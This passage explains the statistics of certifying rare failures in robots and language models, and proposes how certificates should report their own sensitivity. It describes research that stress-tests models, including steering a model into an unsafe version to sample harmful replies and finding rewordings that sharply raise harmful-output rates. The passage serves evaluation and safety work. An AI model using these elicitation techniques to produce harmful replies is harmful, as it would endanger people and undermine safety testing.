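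If a particular kind of failure appears in none of n runs, a ceiling on the weights also lets the tester bound its real rate. The 95% upper limit is about 3W/n, where W is the largest weight the failure could have. With 10,000 runs, that limit is 0.03% for ordinary simulation, 0.06% if weights can reach 2 and 0.15% if they can reach 5. So although importance sampling gives a more precise estimate of the failures the tester expected, it gives weaker evidence about the rest.

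### Missed failure regions

Rare failures often fall into separate regions, each with its own most likely situation. A reliable simulation has to target all the regions that matter.

Suppose the robot's load follows a normal distribution. The robot stops too late if the load is at least four standard deviations above average, and its wheels lose their grip if the load is at least three standard deviations below. The tester knows only about the heavy-load failures, so she centres the simulated loads four standard deviations above average. After 10,000 runs, she would estimate a failure rate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of only 2%. The true failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻³, about 44 times higher. Her simulation would produce a light-load failure about once in 780 billion runs, and that failure would have a weight of at least 485 million.

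*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in a family of examples with two such regions. The estimate settles near the probability of the region the tester targeted, and the error calculated from the runs stays small. A longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), explains that the results look the same as if the missing region did not exist. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because it gives enormous weights to runs that are too rare to appear in practice.

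Automatic searches can also miss failures. The cross-entropy method starts with a lenient definition of failure, shifts the simulation towards the runs that meet it, then tightens the definition and repeats. Arief and colleagues tried a simple version on a problem with two failure regions. It found only one, and its estimates of the failure probability were about 50% too low, even though their estimated relative error was usually below 5%. Estimates from another common technique, which repeatedly copies the runs that come closest to failing, were 30 to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search that could target two regions at once did well, but the tester has to know to allow for two. In an example with three regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that the third became easy to overlook as failures became rarer.

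### A cautious upper bound

Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. Their method assumes that if the robot fails in one situation, it also fails in any situation that is at least as extreme in every respect. A safe run therefore implies that the robot is safe in every milder situation. If the robot stops safely for a person moving at 2 metres a second while carrying 50 kg, it should also stop for slower people with lighter loads.

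The tester first collects some runs and marks every situation that the safe runs show to be safe. She counts all other situations as failures, whether or not she has tested them. This enlarged failure region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least the true failure rate. She then estimates that probability with importance sampling. This is safer than before because she knows the region's boundary and can search it for every point the simulation needs to target.

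The boundary can be very jagged, which creates thousands of points to target. The researchers therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother one, and adjust it until every situation it treats as safe is one that the safe runs have cleared. They tested the method on a simulated car following a human driver who changes speed at random for a minute. Smoothing the boundary reduced the number of points to target from 5,644 to 42. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The researchers estimate that their method would take about 400 seconds to check a crash rate of one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary simulation.

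The bound depends on the assumption that danger only increases with severity. The robot's camera might work in dim light and in full sun but fail when low sun reflects off a polished floor. A safe run in brighter light would then wrongly count the reflection as safe. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for systems like this. Learned systems can have such isolated weaknesses, so the assumption needs separate evidence.

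### When one region is enough

In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021), several of the same researchers argue that testers don't always need to find every region. They show that under standard conditions, targeting only the most likely region gives an accurate estimate as failures become very rare. The other regions contribute almost nothing because their probability shrinks much faster. These regions can still make the estimator's theoretical variance very large, but only through runs that a simulation of moderate length will almost never include.

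In one test, they estimated the chance that a running total of ten random steps ever exceeds a limit, a problem with ten points to target. With 10,000 runs, targeting only the most important point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a margin of 0.52 × 10⁻⁸. Targeting all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, with a margin twice as wide. In another test, they estimated how often random noise would make a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 points took a week of computing, but the estimates were almost the same whether the simulation targeted one point or 41, and these estimates agreed with ordinary simulation wherever that was feasible.

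The result changes if two failure regions are equally likely. When the running total could fail by going too high or too low, targeting only the high side gave an estimate of 0.94 × 10⁻⁷, about half the correct value of 1.93 × 10⁻⁷, even though the reported margin was only 7%. A twofold error might not matter to a firm whose limit is ten times its estimate.

The two lines of work are compatible. Bai and colleagues assume that the tester has found the most likely region. They could search for it because they knew the mathematical form of the systems they tested. The tester who simulated only heavy loads had found the less likely region, so their result would not apply to her. A firm that can study a robot only by running it may be unable to tell whether it has found the most likely region.

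### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers of language models face a similar problem because they test thousands of prompts and then serve billions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulation of everyday use can't measure a behaviour precisely when it is rare enough.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst prompt from a much smaller test. They use the fact that a prompt that gets a safe reply today may get a harmful one on another attempt. They first measure each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score:

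ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a share of 1/1,000 and the tenth-highest has 10/1,000. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, the analyst extends the line to a share of 1/100,000 and converts the score at that point back into a probability. The line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For one common type of distribution, the relationship is roughly a straight line at the high end.

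The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

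The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. In a smaller test that sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, because only ten points determine the line. They also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which may not be true if attackers adapt.

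### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

The forecasts need a value of p for each prompt, and measuring a small p by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce that number in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. They then sample from a blend of the original and unsafe versions, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the blend was.

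Harmful replies that don't appear in a test can still occur on rare occasions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the questions. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

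That comparison left out questions for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful replies, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates. For one question, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², too small to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply that the original might give, the estimate could be far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the unsafe version produces many more harmful replies.

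An estimate that is precise for one prompt can also be far off for another prompt that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

Their estimates for many prompts did predict the worst risk among unseen prompts. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to make forecasts and the other 70% to check them. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of almost every question in both groups.

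### Leaving out the highest scores

Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten scores, so a leave-one-out check is quick and needs no new replies from the model. The analyst removes one of the ten prompts, moves the eleventh into the group, recalculates the shares, and refits the line.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a 0.02% chance of producing a harmful reply, the tenth-riskiest has a chance of 1.4 in a million, and all the highest scores lie exactly on a line. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 3.4%. Even though the scores fit the line perfectly, removing the riskiest prompt cuts the forecast to 0.9%, about a quarter of its original value. Removing any one of the next nine instead gives a forecast of at most 4.3%.

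If the riskiest prompt has a 1% chance instead, the forecast jumps to 56%, and removing that prompt brings it back to 0.9%. The developer should not simply adopt the lower figure, because a prompt already in the test has a higher risk than that. The large change suggests that the riskiest prompt may belong to a different group from the others, and the developer could look for similar prompts.

The check would give no such warning in the first test, with its neat line. But suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that produces a harmful reply half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 prompts in real use would contain about 20. If the test contains none, all ten leave-one-out forecasts would still be below 5%. When a given kind of prompt is missing from the test, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it makes up less than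 0.3% of real use, or up to about 300 prompts in 100,000.

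## What a certificate should report about its own sensitivity

A developer can refit a forecast without its riskiest prompt to see how much the forecast depends on that prompt. People who rely on the certificate can learn this only if the developer publishes the result or enough data to work it out. Current proposals for certifying AI systems differ widely in how much they disclose.

### What current certificates disclose

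In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for regulators. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer must then show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate does not exceed that probability. Levy and Perl use the example of camera software for a car's emergency brakes, with a maximum of one failure in a billion, a figure they borrow from aviation.

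The test uses two programs. For each image of a pedestrian, RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies and records how much confidence the network gives to the likeliest wrong answer in each. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA reads the chance of a misclassification from the tail of the curve. The second program, gRoMA, averages these chances over n images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality:

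margin = √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

Here α is the permitted probability of error. Changing one image moves the average by at most 1/n and does not change the margin, so anyone who knows n can bound the influence of an image. But the margin is very wide. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, gRoMA needs 14,979 images even if its estimated failure rate is zero, whereas the exact binomial limit needs 299 trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, gRoMA needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative.

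A single disturbed copy out of n can change the estimated failure chance by a much larger fraction than 1/n. Suppose 1,000 disturbed copies of one image have an average score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 means a misclassification. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the normal curve gives a failure chance of 0.99 in a billion. If one average copy had scored 0.49, the network would still have classified it correctly, but the estimate would rise to 1.9 in a billion. One such score in 1,000 would hardly affect RoMA's test for normality.

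Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for a language model came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, even though the scores were not normally distributed. An error of that size is acceptable for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed. The developer can then either narrow the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, and state what the certificate no longer covers, or count every possible failure, which is rarely feasible. If the developer narrows the range, a reader would also need to know how many ranges the developer tried.

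gRoMA tests only images that the network classifies correctly before they are disturbed, so its average leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in an undisturbed image. The braking example also doesn't report the number of images or a measured limit, so readers can't tell how much one data point matters.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for certifying language models. The tester writes a program that generates random prompts, runs the model on N of them, counts the k acceptable responses and calculates an exact binomial interval. In one result, Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice for right turns in the rain with at least 90% probability. With a two-sided 95% interval, that claim would fit 36 bad responses out of 36, or 919 out of 1,000. Changing one bad response to a good one would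 reduce the lower bound to 85.5% in the first case but only to 89.9% in the second, so a reader needs N and k as well as the percentage. Lumos makes the population of prompts unusually clear, because the program defines it. Records of individual runs can also expose specific failures, such as one in which another model ignored nearby road barriers and suggested driving ahead.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports enough for a reader to do the calculation. Its program explores a language model's possible replies to a prompt, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probabilities of those that pass a check and those that fail. It labels the prompt risky if the chance of a passing reply is provably below 90%, safe if it is provably at least 90%, and open if the search ends before proving either. The paper applies the exact binomial interval to the number of risky prompts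 among 300.

In a test for toxic language, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 open ones. These counts support a claim that at least 13.8% of such prompts are risky, and with one fewer risky prompt the figure would be 13.5%. How the open prompts are counted matters far more. Wadhwa and colleagues count them as not risky, which is cautious when the aim is to show danger. Certifying the model as safe would require counting them as risky, and the 95% upper limit on the risky share would then be about 58%.

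It may also be better to leave out all the prompts that share a request, rather than one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues combined 50 requests with many adversarial instructions, so each request appears in about six of the 300 prompts. If the toxicity check misjudged one request, all six labels could be wrong, and the 13.8% could fall to 12.0%. Outsiders can look for such errors when a model's weights are public, because the code and prompts are public too.

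### Precedents in drug regulation

The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes ICH E9, an international guideline on the statistics of clinical trials. If a trial's plan has no procedure for outliers, the guideline calls for one analysis with the actual values and at least one other that removes the outliers or reduces their effect. The report must then discuss any differences between the results. This is close to a leave-one-out analysis, but it covers only values that someone has identified as outliers.

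ICH E9 is stricter about leaving patients out of the main analysis, and requires researchers to justify every exclusion. They can exclude ineligible patients without risking bias only if they measured the entry criterion before assigning treatments, can detect violations objectively, examine all patients equally closely, and exclude everyone found to violate the criterion. For the warehouse robot, these conditions would stop a firm from rewatching only its failed trials to look for a reason to discard them.

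Bioequivalence trials check whether two versions of a drug reach the blood in the same way. *Outliers in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2020), a lecture on these trials, explains that researchers must decide whom to exclude before the laboratory analyses the blood samples. European and World Health Organization guidelines allow them to exclude outliers only if the trial plan includes a procedure for doing so and there is a justified reason, such as vomiting soon after taking the drug.

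ICH E9(R1), an addendum that the FDA published as non-binding guidance in 2021, recommends planning sensitivity analyses in advance. One example is a tipping-point analysis, which finds how wrong an assumption must be to change the conclusion. Suppose the robot's firm runs 1,000 trials, loses the results of ten, and records no failures in the rest. The 1% claim still holds if up to four of the lost trials were failures, but not if five or more were. A reviewer can then ask whether five failures are plausible. They might be if collisions tend to break the camera, but not if a technician deleted the files by accident.

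The addendum also advises analysts to change assumptions in a structured way, since changing several at once makes it hard to tell which one matters. The trial report should state whether the researchers planned each analysis in advance, added it before they knew who had received which treatment, or added it afterwards. These rules concern assumptions and gaps in the data, so they don't require anyone to report the effect of a single patient.

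### Rules for reporting AI evaluations

Recent guidance on AI evaluations concentrates on describing the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators who adjust a test as they go should document each change, their reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The document mainly covers capability tests and doesn't cover how to interpret results. Its advice on choosing and designing tests doesn't include measuring the effect of a single test item.

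A voluntary code of practice in the European Union includes a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) for the few companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the chapter's third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold under real conditions) and reproducibility. A leave-one-out check could help demonstrate these properties, but it is not one of the three requirements.

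Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* has the most direct list of what to publish. It proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. The list does not include the effect of single test items.

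The US agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a separate report, introduced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may hide assumptions or misstate uncertainty. It uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate each item's difficulty. An unexpectedly hard item may well be faulty, but its difficulty doesn't show how much the overall result would change without it.

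### What a sensitivity statement could include

No regulator or standards body prescribes the sensitivity statement proposed here. It combines drug regulators' rules on exclusions with statistical measures of sensitivity.

The first item is the smallest number of changes that reverses the decision, with separate figures for removing passes, changing passes to failures and adding failures. The figures for a clean record and a 1% claim at 95% confidence show why one number isn't enough:

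| Clean trials | Passes to remove | Passes to change | Failures to add | Limit now | Limit after changing one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.997% | 1.58% |
| 473 | 175 | 2 | 2 | 0.63% | 0.999% |
| 1,000 | 702 | 5 | 5 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

For a certificate based on a count, readers could calculate all these figures from the numbers of trials and failures, as critics of the fragility index would point out, but many would not, so it helps to print them. The number of changed passes should come before the number of removed passes, which makes the certificate look less sensitive. Dividing the number of changed passes by the number of trials gives the decision breakdown point.

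Second, the certificate should report how far the limit moves after each change, since either a tiny movement or a large one can reverse the decision. Two or three significant figures are usually enough, because more would suggest a precision the test doesn't have. The 299-trial case needs more digits to show that removing one pass raises the limit just above 1%.

Third, if particular data points decide the result, the certificate should identify them and report whether anyone has checked them. Readers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard could judge the two decisive votes once researchers had published the prompts. For a design from the scenario approach, the obvious points to list are the support samples. In a test record with no failures, no single pass stands out, so the firm should report how thoroughly it checked all of them. The log that Salako and Muhammad describe for a driving monitor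 is a useful model because it marks which decisions reviewers had to judge by reconstructing what would have happened. If many passes depend on reconstructions, one flaw in the simulator could change them all. However, publishing the data points can reveal personal data or secret test questions.

The fourth item is the rule for excluding trials, with the date the firm finalized it and the number of trials it removed. No rule can cover every mishap, and a bad one might force the firm to keep a trial in which the robot was never switched on. ICH E9 sensibly suggests publishing the result both with and without the disputed trial.

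The statement should next give the method and say whether refitting confirmed its result. For a count, the firm can recalculate the limit exactly. For a fitted model, the statement should say whether the firm found a set of points that reverses the decision on refitting, proved a minimum size for such a set, or searched without finding one. Proofs and repeated training runs can be expensive, but the firm can label its result correctly without them.

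Finally, the statement should list the kinds of data that nobody examined, such as training examples, calibration examples and situations missing from the test. The list is more useful, and less likely to become a standard disclaimer, if the firm names specific gaps, such as "no trials on wet floors", and explains whether the certificate excludes those conditions or covers them on the assumption that they make no difference.

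### A completed statement for the 299 trials

Suppose the firm started 301 runs and excluded two because the test person never stepped into the robot's path. It might publish this statement:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot fails in at most 1% of trials drawn from normal working conditions on dry floors |
| Confidence | 95%, meaning that the procedure passes a robot with a failure rate above 1% at most one time in 20 |
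| Record | No failures in 299 trials; exact one-sided upper limit 0.997% |
| Remove one pass | Limit 1.0002%; claim fails |
| Change one pass to a failure | Limit 1.58%; claim fails |
| Add one failure | Limit 1.57%; claim fails |
| Review of the passes | Two people watched all 299 videos; 297 are clear, and a shelf hides the final stopping distance in two |
| Exclusions | Two of 301 runs, under a rule written before testing: exclude any run in which the person does not enter the path |
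| Earlier attempts | None with this robot or an earlier version |
| Method | Exact recalculation; no search or approximation |
| Not examined | Effect of single training images; errors shared by many trials; wet floors, which the claim excludes |

A reviewer could start by comparing the number of wrong passes that would overturn the claim (one) with the number of passes the firm can't verify (two). If both unverified passes were failures, the limit would be 2.09%. The reviewer should ask for other evidence about those two runs, such as readings from the robot's distance sensor, and refuse the certificate if there isn't any. The firm could then plan a new test of 628 trials that counts doubtful passes as failures and allows up to two failures.

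The excluded runs are less worrying because the firm wrote the exclusion rule beforehand, and the robot could not pass or fail when nobody entered its path. The reviewer should still check that the firm applied the rule to every run and that the robot hadn't blocked the person's way. If she counted both excluded runs as failures, the limit would be 2.08%.

She can largely ignore the reversal caused by removing one pass, because the limit hardly changes. The rise to 1.58% matters if 1% is a firm boundary. If the warehouse's safety analysis allows a 2% failure rate, the robot would still be acceptable after one failure, though it would not qualify for the 1% certificate.

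### Confidential test items and who should run the check

Publishing the data points that determine a certificate can make the test useless. Suppose a chatbot fails on 12 of 1,000 secret prompts, which gives an upper limit of 1.94% on its failure rate. The evaluator sends the 12 prompts to the developer, who blocks only those prompts. A second run on the same 1,000 prompts produces no failures and lowers the limit to 0.30%, but the chatbot would still fail on about 1.2% of new prompts.

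Developers need to know about failures to fix them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. It also recommends keeping a large share of test items private. The public version of a sensitivity statement could give the counts, how much the limit moved, and a general description of the decisive points. An independent assessor could see the points themselves. Once the developer has seen a failed prompt, the evaluator should stop using it as test evidence and draw a new prompt from the same population.

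The developer is often the only party that can run every check. Retraining without a few examples requires the training data and a lot of computing power. Wadhwa and colleagues' method needs the model's probabilities for each next word, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial chatbot. Levy and Perl's method needs only the system's outputs and their confidence scores, so an outside body could repeat it more easily.

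But the developer also gains from a favourable result. An independent assessor should therefore hold the original test log, decide on exclusions without knowing the outcomes, and recalculate the figures. Europe's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already requires independent external evaluators, unless a company shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that complies or can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption would be a poor reason to skip the sensitivity check, because two equally safe models can have test records of very different sizes.

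### Better figures without a safer system

If regulators rewarded certificates that take more changes to overturn, developers could improve that figure without improving their systems.

The simplest way to make a certificate look less sensitive is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose the robot's camera makes ten decisions in each of the 299 runs, and the firm reports 2,990 clean trials. The upper limit falls to 0.10%, and overturning the 1% claim seems to take 21 changed outcomes instead of one, although the robot and the evidence are the same. To prevent this, the firm has to define in advance what counts as an independent trial, and the reviewer should test what happens when a whole run, day or group of related prompts changes together.

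A firm could also add 701 easy runs in empty, well-lit aisles. With 1,000 clean trials, five outcomes would have to change to overturn the claim, but the record would no longer represent normal working conditions. Fixing the mix of conditions before testing and reporting results for each condition would expose the padding.

A scoring program that misses most failures can make a certificate look stronger than it is. Comparing the program's results with human judgements on a representative sample of trials may not reveal this, because 100 trials of a robot with a 1% failure rate contain only about one failure. The assessor can also stage failures, such as runs in which the robot is made to stop too late, and check whether the program records them.

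Loosening the claim can also keep it valid when one outcome changes. With the same 299 passes, a 1.6% limit still holds if one pass becomes a failure, because the recalculated limit is 1.58%. That claim is fair if 1.6% is safe enough, but the developer shouldn't choose the figure after seeing the results. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority fix the acceptable failure rate before testing, which would prevent the developer from loosening the claim.

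When a certificate depends on a fitted model, a developer can benefit from doing a weak search for influential points. Freund and Hopkins found that weak searches had made some published studies look sturdier than they were. A reviewer can run a better search, but only if the developer provides the data and code.
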